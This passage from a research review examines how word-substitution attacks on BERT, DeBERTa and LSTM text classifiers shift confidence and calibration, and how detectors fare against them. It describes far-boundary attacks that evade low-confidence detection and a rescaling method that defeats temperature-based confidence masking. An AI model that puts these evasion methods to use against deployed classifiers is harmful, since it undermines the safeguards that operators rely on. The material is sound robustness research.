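| SNLI | 3 | 8.3 | 68% | 76% | 75% |

These averages include only wrong predictions, so each one is also the ECE on the successful attacks. Results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, were 1 to 3 points lower on SST-2 and AG News.

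Text length probably explains part of the large differences between datasets. SST-2 and Yelp both have two labels, but mean confidence under TextFooler was 14 points lower on Yelp, where the texts are eight times as long. Searches usually stop at the first label change, and the last edit usually moves the prediction less in a long text. The last edit must move the log-odds by at least 1.3 for a text to end at 78% confidence, but by at least 0.6 for it to end at 65%.

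A second experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They took BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 and attacked it on Yelp reviews. Mean confidence on the successful attacks was 61% under TextFooler and 64% under BAE, compared with 78% and 87% on SST-2. The training data were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the texts. Length may be only part of the cause, because restaurant reviews also differ from film reviews in subject and vocabulary. Attacking the same reviews cut to different lengths would separate these causes.

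The number of labels may matter too. With four labels, as in AG News, a wrong label can win with less than half of the probability if the rest is spread over the other three. This could help explain why AG News has the lowest confidence, although its texts are much shorter than Yelp's. SNLI has three labels and higher confidence than AG News, but it also has the shortest texts. Four datasets are too few to show how much each factor contributes.

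How often attacks succeed seems to depend less on the model than on the dataset. Colombo and colleagues ran nine attacks on BERT and RoBERTa and found that success rates differed little between the two models but by more than 20 percentage points between datasets.

BAE produced more confident errors than TextFooler on all four datasets. One possible reason is that BAE succeeds mostly on texts in which a single word decides the label, and changing that word would tend to move the text far past the decision boundary. On SST-2, BAE succeeded on only 57% of the texts it attacked, compared with 96% for TextFooler, so its successes may be a more selective sample. Another possible reason is that BAE's replacements reverse the meaning more often, in which case the classifier's high confidence is justified.

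The 61% confidence for BAE on AG News may describe a looser attack than the other studies used. Yang and colleagues report a 75% success rate for BAE on this dataset, while Yin and colleagues report 14% for BERT, and the results of Raina and colleagues for DeBERTa imply about 16%. The studies probably used different settings for BAE.

### From confident errors to the whole test set

Overall calibration depends on the number of errors as well as the classifier's confidence in them. TextFooler changed BERT's predicted label for 88.6% of all SST-2 test texts and reduced its accuracy to 3.3%. BERT's mean confidence was 78% on the flipped texts and must lie between 50 and 100% on the others, so its mean confidence over the whole test set was 0.72 to 0.78 above its accuracy. The same calculation for BAE gives a gap of only 0.30 to 0.54, because BERT still classified 39% of the texts correctly.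 ECE is at least as large as these gaps. TextFooler therefore damaged overall calibration more, even though BERT was more confident in its errors under BAE.

Raina and colleagues (2024) also measured confidence before and after an attack, using DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews. They reported a mean confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 89% on clean texts. When they attacked the test set with PWWS, mean confidence was 86% and accuracy was 20%. They do not state whether the 86% includes texts on which the attack failed.

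The overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy depends little on which texts the 86% covers. If it covers the whole test set, the gap was 0.66. If it covers only the successful attacks, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.70, assuming the remaining texts kept their original confidence. If it covers all the attacked texts but not those DeBERTa had already misclassified, the gap was between 0.64 and 0.67. On clean texts it was only 0.08.

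PWWS may have damaged DeBERTa's calibration mostly by causing more errors, since these averages do not show that errors under attack were more confident than errors on clean text. The overall mean confidence on clean text was 97%, so the clean errors must have averaged at least 74%, even if every correct prediction had 100% confidence. If the correct predictions averaged 98%, the clean errors averaged 90%, which is higher than the 86% under attack.

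Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, improved accuracy more than confidence. Raina and colleagues tested two versions that create these examples by shifting word embeddings. Accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 20% to 24% with one version and 27% with the other, but mean confidence under attack was still about 87%.

### Searching past the boundary

The attacks described so far could stop as soon as the label changed. In 2022, Yin and colleagues ran far-boundary attacks, which had to continue until the wrong label reached a probability of 0.9, or 0.7 on SNLI. The limits on changes in meaning stayed the same.

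Searching longer cost TextFooler little. The table shows its success rate against BERT and the average number of texts it submitted to the classifier.

| Dataset | Success, near-boundary | Success, far-boundary | Submissions, near-boundary | Submissions, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.1% | 94.8% | 95 | 108 |
| Yelp | 93.8% | 93.7% | 476 | 496 |
| AG News | 81.4% | 77.4% | 334 | 366 |
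| SNLI | 96.7% | 91.4% | 59 | 70 |

BAE's success rate fell more than TextFooler's, from 59% to 52% on SST-2 and from 64% to 51% on SNLI. An attacker who wants confident errors can thus get them with TextFooler while losing almost no successes, but loses some with BAE.

The extra edits can be very small. In one example, BERT was 100% confident in its label for a text saying that the Steelers, an American football team, "still rock with six rings". Replacing "rock" with "trembles" changed the label, with 57% confidence. Also replacing "still" with "again" raised confidence in the wrong label to 95%. In another example, about a company's investment in Japan, the near-boundary attack replaced "company" with "firm" and reached 63% confidence in the wrong label. The far-boundary attack reached 95% after three replacements. One of these changed "years" to "decades", which alters the facts of the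 story, but a reader would still assign the same topic.

Human ratings of meaning preservation barely fell, and the longer search added few grammatical errors, which Yin and colleagues counted with software. The ratio of errors to those in the original texts rose from 1.117 to 1.129 on SST-2 and from 1.209 to 1.233 on Yelp. The rating procedure follows *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), which asked people whether they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The average rating can stay nearly the same even if the sentiment of a minority of texts has reversed, so the ratings do not show whether the original labels still apply.

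### Low confidence as a sign of attack

If attacks leave texts near the decision boundary, a simple defence is to flag texts that the classifier labels with low confidence. Yin and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. They set a confidence threshold that flagged 10% of the clean texts, then counted how many adversarial texts fell below it. The baseline for the results below is 10%, the share of adversarial texts that flagging at random at the same rate would catch.

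| Dataset | TextFooler, near-boundary | TextFooler, far-boundary | BAE, near-boundary | BAE, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.0% | 31.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| AG News | 95.2% | 82.0% | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| Yelp | 73.9% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| SNLI | 56.7% | 26.8% | 41.4% | 18.3% |

On SST-2, raising the confidence of the wrong label made this defence far less useful. It caught less than half as many TextFooler texts and did barely better than chance on BAE. Its detection rate for TextBugger, an attack that makes small spelling changes, fell similarly, from 72% to 35%. On AG News, the defence still caught about 80% of the far-boundary texts from TextFooler and BAE, and on Yelp it caught slightly more of BAE's far-boundary texts than of its near-boundary ones.

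Every far-boundary text in AG News has at least 90% confidence, so a threshold must be above 0.9 to catch any of them. The AG News result therefore implies that BERT gives most clean articles more confidence than it gives most far-boundary texts, even though Yin and colleagues chose the 0.9 minimum to make the two average confidences similar. The averages can match if most clean texts are very close to 100% and a few are much lower, while the attacked texts cluster in between. A confidence histogram with bins of width 0.1 would put nearly all of these texts in the top bar, but narrower bins above 0.9 should separate many of them.

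The SST-2 threshold must also be above 0.9, because it catches some far-boundary texts. Yet 36% of TextFooler's near-boundary texts and 55% of BAE's, which come from attacks that stop at the first label change, were above the threshold. If the threshold was about the same in both tests, more than a third of TextFooler's ordinary successes on SST-2 and more than half of BAE's had over 90% confidence. This fits the averages of 78% and 87% that Yang and colleagues found. Most searches stop near the boundary, but for short sentences "near-boundary" is a poor description of a large minority of the results.

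Even a 64% detection rate may be of limited use when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are successful TextFooler attacks. The threshold would catch 64 of them but also flag 990 clean texts, so only 6% of the flagged texts would be attacks. With far-boundary attacks, the figure would be 3%, and a person would have to read about 30 flagged texts to find one attack.

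### What confidence leaves out

More elaborate detectors did not always do better than a confidence threshold. RDE, for example, checks how closely a text's internal representation resembles those of training texts with the predicted label. It caught 63% of near-boundary TextFooler texts on SST-2, about as many as the confidence threshold, but only 32% of far-boundary ones. Yin and colleagues showed that the near-boundary texts RDE caught tended to have a smaller difference between the top two probabilities than those it missed. RDE was therefore partly measuring low confidence indirectly.

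ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues built, looks at how stable the prediction is when something changes. It combines two measurements.

1. For model uncertainty, run the same text through the classifier ten times, randomly switching off some of the network's internal units on each run. Record how much the label probabilities vary.
2. For data uncertainty, make 100 copies of the text with randomly hidden words and record how far the probability of the predicted label falls on average.
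3. Compare each measurement with the values for clean texts, and convert it to a p-value, the share of clean texts with a value at least as high.
4. Multiply the two p-values. A small product suggests an attack.

On SST-2, ADDMU detected 67% of near-boundary TextFooler texts and around 60% of far-boundary ones. For BAE, it detected 46% and 51%, respectively. So a classifier can assign 95% confidence to an unstable prediction, and its softmax output does not show the instability. The comparison slightly favours ADDMU, because its settings were chosen using attacked validation texts, while a confidence threshold needs only clean ones. ADDMU must also run the classifier many times for each text.

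Unstable predictions do not guarantee detection either. On SNLI, ADDMU detected 48% of BAE's adversarial examples, but only 35% when the search continued past the decision boundary. Yin and colleagues suggest that hiding random words works less well when the label depends on how two sentences are related.

### Reconstructing the top bar of a reliability diagram

These studies mainly report averages, success rates and detection rates, which do not show how confidence and accuracy vary from bin to bin. Work from 2025 and 2026 only partly fills this gap. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) tests GAversary, a stronger attack based on a genetic algorithm, on BERT and two older types of network. The paper's main results cover accuracy, the share of words changed and similarity to the original text. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) examines changes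 in DistilBERT's confidence, but without an automated search for edits. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes calibration diagrams under attack, but for the confidence that large language models state in words. *JevAdvBench* (2026) notes that researchers still usually use harmless inputs to test the practice of withholding low-confidence decisions.

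The figures from Yin and colleagues give an upper limit for one bar of the reliability diagram, the accuracy of predictions with over 90% confidence. For example, BERT classified 92.4% of SST-2 texts correctly before TextFooler and 4.5% after, so the attack flipped its prediction on 87.9% of the texts. In 36% of these cases, BERT's confidence was above the detection threshold and therefore above 0.9, so errors in the top bin make up 31.7% of all test texts. Even if every text that BERT still classified correctly is also in that bin, accuracy there is at most 4.5 / (4.5 + 31.7), or about 12%.

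The table repeats the calculation for near-boundary attacks on three datasets. The first two columns of numbers are percentages of all test texts.

| Dataset and attack | Still correct | Errors above 0.9, at least | Top-bin accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 4.5% | 31.7% | 12% |
| SST-2, BAE | 38.3% | 29.7% | 56% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 6.0% | 23.6% | 20% |
| Yelp, BAE | 44.9% | 16.3% | 73% |
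| AG News, TextFooler | 17.7% | 3.7% | 83% |
| AG News, BAE | 81.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

The true bars could be much shorter than these limits because the calculation leaves out errors between 0.9 and the threshold, and confident mistakes that BERT already made on clean texts. It also assumes that the threshold was similar in the near- and far-boundary tests and that the texts in the detection tests were typical of all successful attacks. Even so, the limits for TextFooler on SST-2 and Yelp are low enough to show that high confidence became almost useless as a sign of a correct prediction, although the search was not designed to produce high confidence. The limits for AG News are too loose to show whether the same happened.

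### When an edit changes the right answer

All these calculations count a changed label as an error, but the human relabelling by Yin and colleagues suggests the classifier was sometimes right. In one BAE example, the attack replaced "bright" with "bad" in a sentence about the "sheen" of new films. The sentence became negative, so BERT's new label was correct.

Changed sentiment was more common among the texts that ADDMU missed than among those it caught. On SST-2, the sentiment had changed in 36% of the missed TextFooler texts and 60% of the missed BAE texts. On Yelp, annotators judged that it had changed in 41% of the TextFooler texts that ADDMU missed and 21% of those it caught. For BAE, the figures were 43% and 23%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a text whose sentiment has really changed resembles ordinary examples of its new label, so it is hard to detect.

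Weighting each pair of figures by ADDMU's catch rate gives an estimate for all successful attacks. On SST-2, the sentiment changed in about 21% of TextFooler texts and 39% of BAE texts. On Yelp, the estimates are 25% and 28%. These are higher than the drops of 7 to 17 points that Garg and Ramakrishnan found when people labelled original and attacked texts. Part of the difference may be ordinary disagreement, since people also disagree with the official labels of some clean reviews, and the relabelling results include no clean texts for comparison. The estimates are therefore probably too high, but attacks still change the sentiment too often to ignore.

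The effect of changed labels on a reliability diagram depends on which confidence bins they fall in. If the SST-2 texts with over 90% confidence resemble those that ADDMU missed, which is plausible but untested, then 60% of BAE's apparent errors in the top bin are correct predictions. Rescoring them would raise the limit on accuracy in that bin from 56 to 82%. For TextFooler, the limit would rise from 12 to 44%.

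A researcher could also discard these texts, because an edit that changes the right answer is not a valid attack. The limits are then 76% for BAE and 18% for TextFooler. The two corrections give similar results for BAE but very different ones for TextFooler, which left few correct predictions in the bin. A diagram of attacked sentiment predictions is hard to interpret unless its makers say which correction, if any, they used.

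The lower bars should change less, since fewer of the low-confidence texts seem to have changed sentiment. About one in seven of the texts that ADDMU caught on SST-2 had changed sentiment, so a bar at zero for successful attacks would rise to about 0.14. Rescoring all successful attacks on SST-2 would cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.87 to about 0.48 for BAE and from 0.78 to about 0.58 for TextFooler. BERT would still be heavily overconfident on these texts, but BAE would no longer produce the larger gap.

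## Attack experiments on recurrent classifiers

When the same attack targets the same texts, a recurrent classifier usually loses more accuracy than a fine-tuned transformer. It is harder to establish how confident the recurrent classifier is in its wrong predictions, because the best-matched comparison gives no confidence figures for its recurrent network and the experiments that do are small.

### The same attacks on an LSTM and a transformer

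Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, attacked three classifiers of film reviews: an LSTM, RoBERTa and a convolutional network (CNN). The CNN processes groups of two to four neighbouring words and, unlike the LSTM, keeps no running summary of the text. The test texts were 2,000 long reviews from IMDB and all 1,821 test sentences from SST-2.

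Each classifier was tested against four word-replacement attacks. The random attack swaps randomly chosen words for random synonyms. The prioritized attack also chooses words at random, but picks the synonym that most changes the probability of the correct label. The genetic attack keeps a population of edited texts and improves it over several rounds. PWWS, the synonym attack from 2019, ranks the words before replacing them. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly.

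| Attack | LSTM, IMDB | CNN, IMDB | RoBERTa, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | CNN, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 86.0 | 93.4 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 94.9 |
| Random | 64.7 | 73.0 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 87.2 |
| Prioritized | 3.2 | 14.0 | 41.5 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 68.9 |
| Genetic | 1.2 | 10.7 | 47.7 | 21.3 | 19.6 | 40.8 |
| PWWS | 1.6 | 10.2 | 41.0 | 28.6 | 28.1 | 57.4 |

The PWWS attack succeeded on about 98% of the IMDB reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly and 56% of those that RoBERTa had. On SST-2, the figures were 66% and 40%. RoBERTa's higher accuracy before the attack explains little of the difference.

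Recurrence does not seem to be the main cause either. On SST-2, the accuracy of the CNN, which is not recurrent, was within two points of the LSTM's under every attack. Both networks started from ready-made word embeddings and learned everything else from the labelled reviews. RoBERTa's pre-training on general text, or its much greater size, is therefore a more likely explanation. Recurrence may matter more on long reviews, where the LSTM's accuracy was 3 points below the CNN's before the attacks and 8 to 11 points below it under attack.

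The set-up may make RoBERTa look more robust than it is. The model processed at most the first 256 tokens of each IMDB review, so replacing a word beyond that point could not affect its prediction. This would weaken the random and prioritized attacks most, because they do not search for influential words.

### What the accuracy figures imply for calibration

With two labels, a classifier's confidence in its prediction is between 0.5 and 1, so the LSTM's mean confidence under PWWS on IMDB was somewhere between 0.48 and 0.98 above its accuracy. For RoBERTa, the gap was between 0.09 and 0.59.

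The ranges overlap, but the LSTM was very probably worse calibrated than RoBERTa. PWWS changed RoBERTa's predicted label on about 52% of the reviews. Even if RoBERTa had 100% confidence in all its other predictions, it would need to average about 80% confidence on the flipped reviews to reach the LSTM's minimum gap of 0.48. That is higher than BERT's averages of 65 to 75% on successful attacks against Yelp reviews, which are also long. For two IMDB reviews whose predicted label an attack changed, Mozes and colleagues report RoBERTa confidences of only 60% and 54%.

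On SST-2, it is less certain which model has the larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Under the genetic attack, RoBERTa's accuracy was 40.8% and the LSTM's was 21.3%, so RoBERTa would have the larger gap if its mean confidence were at least 20 points higher than the LSTM's. That is possible, since BERT's mean confidence in its errors on these short sentences was 78 to 87% under three other attacks.

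Knowing the LSTM's mean confidence on IMDB after the PWWS attack would be enough to estimate its ECE closely. Only 1.6% of its predictions were correct after the attack, so its ECE must be within 0.016 of its mean confidence, whatever the choice of bins. If the LSTM averaged 60% confidence, its ECE would be about 0.6, and if it averaged 95%, its ECE would be about 0.95.

### An attack that steers the network's state

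The few published confidence values for an attacked LSTM come from Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their white-box attack goes through the text once, from beginning to end, and uses edits to steer the network's state (its running summary of the text) as a controller steers a machine.

1. At each word, compute a small shift in the word's embedding that would push the state further from the one the original text would have produced.
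2. List 20 similar words that fit after the previous four words, using the language model GPT-2 and a tool that identifies parts of speech.
3. Keep the candidates whose embeddings lie in roughly the same direction as the computed shift, and use the one closest to the original word.
4. Move on to the next word without returning to earlier ones.

Unlike TextFooler, this procedure does not stop when the label changes, so it can carry a text well past the decision boundary.

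Deka and colleagues tested the attack on an LSTM that classified 82.7% of IMDB reviews correctly. In one example, the LSTM gave a hostile review a 99.99% probability of being negative. After the attack changed nine of the review's 66 words, the LSTM labelled it positive with 97.88% confidence. The log-odds of the wrong label rose by about 13, an average of 1.4 per changed word.

The new label is wrong, but the attack also changed the review's meaning. It replaced "really bad" with "really fantastic", so the review now opens with praise. The review still complains of a "poor story", calls the film "garbage" and says the writer would never watch it again, so most readers would probably still consider it negative. In a second example, the LSTM classified a favourable review as negative after the attack, with a confidence that Deka and colleagues call very high but do not quantify. That attack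 introduced the phrase "extremely flawed", which makes the original label more doubtful than in the first example.

These examples show that an LSTM can be highly confident in a wrong label after an attack, but not how often this happens, because Deka and colleagues report neither a success rate nor a distribution of confidence for text. They do report success rates for other kinds of data. In one of those tests, a small recurrent network read body-worn sensors. It was over 99.99% confident that a person was standing and, after the attack, over 99.99% confident that the person was walking. Unlike words, sensor readings can be changed by tiny amounts.

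### Do edits accumulate along a text?

Deka and colleagues also derived a limit on how far an attack can move the state. Using a continuous-time approximation of the network, they found a bound of this form:

distance between the two states at time t ≤ C × γ(t) × exp(∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

Here C is a constant, γ(t) is the network's total sensitivity to the edited inputs, and β(s) measures how strongly the state depends on its own earlier value. Because β(s) appears in the exponent, the connections from one state to the next affect the bound more than those from the input. In principle, the effect of an early edit could grow as the network processes more of the text.

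This could explain why PWWS reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 1.6% on long reviews but only to 28.6% on single sentences. But the formula gives only a maximum, and a real network's state may move much less. The CNN also did far worse on long reviews than on sentences (10.2% against 28.1%), although it has no state in which edits could accumulate. A simpler explanation for both networks is that a long review gives the attacker more words to replace.

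It is not known whether recurrent networks are also less confident in their errors on long texts, as BERT appears to be. If a recurrent network's state amplifies edits, the last replacement could move even a long text well past the decision boundary, making the network confident in its error.

### Detecting attacks on a BiLSTM

In their 2022 study of far-boundary attacks, Yin and colleagues ran a small experiment on a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. The network had one layer with 150 hidden units, and it classified 89.3% of clean SST-2 sentences correctly. They attacked it with TextFooler, BAE and far-boundary versions of both.

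Yin and colleagues do not state whether the 0.9 threshold from the main experiments on SST-2 also applied to the BiLSTM. If it did, every far-boundary text in this test was an error with at least 90% confidence. They report neither the number of these texts nor the success rate, so readers cannot tell how easily an attacker can produce such errors.

What Yin and colleagues report is how well four detectors separated attacked texts from clean ones, using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts and 10% of the clean ones flagged, as in the BERT tests, the share of attacks caught is

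1.1 × F1 / (2 − F1)

The table uses this formula for the BiLSTM and gives the published catch rates for BERT. Flagging texts at random would catch 10%.

| Detector and classifier | TextFooler, near-boundary | TextFooler, far-boundary | BAE, near-boundary | BAE, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDMU, BiLSTM | 97% | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| ADDMU, BERT | 67% | 62% | 46% | 51% |
| FGWS, BiLSTM | 83% | 85% | 79% | 75% |
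| FGWS, BERT | 63% | 62% | 38% | 20% |
| RDE, BiLSTM | 9% | 15% | 13% | 22% |
| RDE, BERT | 63% | 32% | 44% | 20% |

ADDMU flags unstable predictions, so its high detection rates suggest that the BiLSTM's wrong labels were less stable than usual. If the 0.9 threshold applied, many of them were unstable despite high confidence.

Attacks tend to insert rare words, and FGWS, the detector that Mozes and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on this. In the PWWS attack on their IMDB LSTM, a typical replaced word occurred about 600 times in the training reviews and its substitute about 33 times. FGWS replaces rare words with common ones of similar meaning, then flags the text if the probability of the predicted label falls by more than a set amount.

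This correction also shows that unknown words cause only part of the accuracy loss. When Mozes and colleagues replaced only the words missing from the LSTM's vocabulary, accuracy on the attacked IMDB reviews rose from 1.6% to 17.3%. With FGWS, which also replaces known but rare words, accuracy rose to 57.1%.

Attacks on the BiLSTM were easier to detect, but this was not true of the LSTM in the earlier experiments. Against PWWS on SST-2, FGWS had an F1 score of 63.4% for the LSTM and 74.2% for RoBERTa. The two studies used different attacks, networks and detector settings, any of which could explain the reversal.

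RDE's catch rate on the BiLSTM was only 9%, probably because its measure of resemblance to the training texts does not work on this network's internal representations. The low rate could also mean that few of the BiLSTM's errors were near the decision boundary, where confidence is low, since RDE mostly caught texts near the boundary with BERT. But RDE should then have done even worse on texts far from the boundary, as it did with BERT, and on the BiLSTM it did slightly better on them. A plain confidence threshold would have tested directly whether the BiLSTM's errors had low confidence, but Yin and colleagues tried one only on transformers.

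### Calibration without an attack

The calibration shift also depends on the classifier's calibration on clean text, which varies widely among recurrent networks. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) compared several LSTM and BERT variants on tasks in English, Danish and Finnish, using adaptive calibration error (ACE), which is similar to ECE but uses equal-count bins.

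The English task was to identify what a user wanted, given a voice command. A standard LSTM and one BERT variant both had 79% accuracy, but ACE was 0.49 for the LSTM and below 0.01 for BERT. Ulmer and colleagues also counted how many of the most probable labels were needed to reach 95% of the total probability for each command. The average was 144 for the LSTM and 1.5 for BERT. An LSTM that is right 79% of the time but spreads its probability over so many labels is probably very underconfident. Averaging the predictions of several LSTMs cut ACE to 0.09 and the average number of labels to about four.

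This is far from the 99.99% confidence that the LSTM gave a film review. An attack's effect on a reliability diagram depends on how well calibrated the classifier was beforehand. If a classifier is underconfident, the first errors from an attack lower its bars towards the diagonal, so ECE can fall before it rises. A recurrent classifier that is already overconfident doesn't get this initial drop in ECE, because its bars are already below the diagonal.

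For Danish and Finnish, Ulmer and colleagues also tested the models on unfamiliar kinds of text. They trained the Danish models to find names in news articles, then tested them on tweets. The Finnish models identified parts of speech, first in text like the training data and then in hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry. The table shows ACE for four of the models. The two BERT variants estimate uncertainty in different ways.

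| Model | Danish, familiar | Danish, unfamiliar | Finnish, familiar | Finnish, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Variational BERT | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| DDU BERT | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The standard LSTM's calibration error fell slightly on unfamiliar text in both languages, while both BERT variants' error rose slightly. The Danish figures for unfamiliar text come from only 109 sequences.

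Ulmer and colleagues conclude that LSTMs gave more reliable uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar text. Part of their evidence is the rank correlation between a model's uncertainty about a word and its loss, a measure of how wrong it was. On this measure, the LSTM had an advantage on unfamiliar text in Danish but not in Finnish. In Danish, its correlation barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.47, while DDU BERT's fell from 0.56 to 0.25. In Finnish, the correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.19 for the LSTM and from 0.39 to 0.26 for DDU BERT, which remained higher.

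Neither result provides much evidence about attacks. These tasks assign a label to each word instead of one to the whole text. On unfamiliar text, the accuracy of the table's four models fell by at most about six points, whereas PWWS cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB by more than 80 points. More importantly, nobody wrote the tweets or hospital records to mislead a particular model. An attacker selects edits using the model's probabilities or gradients, so even a model whose uncertainty is informative on ordinary unfamiliar text may be confidently wrong on the text those edits produce.

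### The missing reliability diagram

None of these four studies includes a reliability diagram for an attacked recurrent classifier. A modest extension of the experiment by Mozes and colleagues would supply one, because their attacks already query the classifier's probabilities.

1. Train an LSTM and fine-tune a transformer on SST-2, and record both classifiers' confidence on every clean test sentence.
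2. Attack every correctly classified sentence with TextFooler and PWWS, using the same limits on meaning for both classifiers. Run each attack twice, stopping once at the first label change and once at 90% confidence in the wrong label.
3. Record the final confidence for all sentences, including those on which the attack failed and those that the classifier had already got wrong.
4. Draw a confidence histogram and a reliability diagram for the whole test set before and after each attack, with the same fixed bins.
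5. Have people relabel a sample of the attacked sentences from each bin, along with some clean ones for comparison.

A reliability diagram would be more informative for SST-2 than for IMDB. After PWWS, the IMDB LSTM was right so rarely that almost every bar in its diagram would be close to zero, and nearly all the information would be in the confidence histogram. The SST-2 LSTM still classified 28.6% of the sentences correctly, enough for the bars to show whether it was more confident on those sentences than on its errors. If the 1,821 test sentences were spread evenly over five bins from 0.5 to 1, each bar would have a standard error of two to three percentage points.

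To isolate the effect of recurrence, the researcher would also need an LSTM that takes its word representations from the pre-trained transformer. If this LSTM's reliability diagram resembled the transformer's, pre-training would explain most of the difference between the two original classifiers. Repeating the attacks on IMDB reviews cut to 20, 50 and 200 words would show whether confidence in the wrong label also falls with review length in a recurrent network.

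## Experiments that change a model's confidence before attacking it

The experiments on transformers and recurrent networks measured the confidence produced by ordinary training, so they cannot show whether confidence itself affects an attack. A few studies have deliberately changed a classifier's confidence and then attacked the classifier. The clearest, from 2024, keeps every predicted label the same, so any difference in the attack's results must come from confidence alone.

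### Same labels, different confidence

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

probability of label k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. In the film-review example, the logits 2.0 and 0.5 gave a confidence of 0.82. With T = 2 the confidence is 0.68, and with T = 0.5 it is 0.95, but the predicted label is "negative" in all three cases. Researchers normally use temperature scaling to repair calibration, choosing the T that gives the highest probability to the true labels of a validation set.

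Raina and colleagues used temperature scaling to worsen calibration rather than improve it. They made two copies of a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, one with a very low temperature and one with a very high temperature. The low temperature raised mean confidence on clean text from 97.1% to 99.98%, and the high one lowered it to 50.00007%. Both copies still classified 89% of clean reviews correctly, because changing the temperature did not change the predicted labels.

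The table shows accuracy after four attacks. In the rows marked "rescaled", the attacker undid the extreme temperature, searched for edits using the corrected probabilities, and then submitted the finished texts to the unmodified copy.

| DeBERTa's confidence | Scores used in the search | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | as served | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
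| Extremely high | as served | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Extremely high | rescaled | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Extremely low | as served | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Extremely low | rescaled | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

Making the model extremely confident raised its accuracy under the PWWS attack from 20% to 59%, but rescaling its confidence brought accuracy back to 20%. The extreme confidence had kept the attack's search from finding adversarial texts that already existed. Raina and colleagues call this an "illusion of robustness".

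The effect was similar in other transformers. Accuracy under PWWS rose from 21% to 53% for BERT and from 21% to 59% for RoBERTa. On AG News, accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 88%, close to the clean accuracy of 94%, so the attack appeared almost ineffective.

### Why the search fails

All four attacks compare the probabilities that a classifier returns for different edits, so they get little information when those probabilities barely change. Raina and colleagues checked this by having PWWS and TextFooler rank the words of each review by importance, once with standard DeBERTa and once with the extremely confident copy. The average rank correlation between the two models was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

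If software stored probabilities exactly, the ranking should not change this much on a two-label task. The correct label's probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing every difference by T keeps the edits in the same order. TextFooler uses only this order, so it would make the same choices at every temperature. But neural-network software normally uses 32-bit numbers, which round a probability to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17.

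The invented probabilities from the film-review attack illustrate how this affects a search. The table gives the log-odds of the correct label, "negative".

| Text | Log-odds | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 1.50 | 0.82 | 1 |
| After adding "engineered" | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1 |
| After adding "circumstances" | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1 |
| After adding "fully" | −0.16 | 0.46 | 0.0000001 |

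At the low temperature, the first two swaps appear to do nothing, although they bring the review most of the way to the decision boundary. TextFooler therefore cannot distinguish them from useless substitutes, and it may never reach the third swap.

Rounding would also explain why extremely low confidence protected DeBERTa less. The smallest step between 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 is about 0.00000006. An average confidence of 50.00007% is about twelve such steps above 50%, which is enough for a coarse ranking. Another sign is that TextFooler's rescaled searches left accuracy at 17.8%, the same as for standard DeBERTa, whichever copy they attacked. PWWS also uses the size of each change in probability, and its results varied slightly with the temperature.

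BAE gained the least from standard confidence and lost the least from extreme confidence. Its results on other datasets suggest that it may succeed mainly on reviews where a single replacement can change the predicted label. If so, it hardly needs a ranking based on confidence, because a changed label can be detected at any temperature.

### What the attacker needs

Rescaling requires the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. Raina and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the temperature. The simpler one fits T to labelled clean texts, as in ordinary recalibration. It worked on the overconfident copy but failed on the underconfident one, whose mean confidence stayed at 50.00004%, probably because the fitting procedure could not find a small enough temperature. The other method attacks a validation set with DeepWordBug at several temperatures and keeps the temperature that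 gives the lowest accuracy. It worked on both copies, but it needs many suspicious-looking queries, whereas the simpler method only submits clean texts.

Platt scaling, a more flexible recalibration method that fits additional parameters, did worse. It left the overconfident copy with an average accuracy of 37% under PWWS, and accuracy varied by about 20 points between runs.

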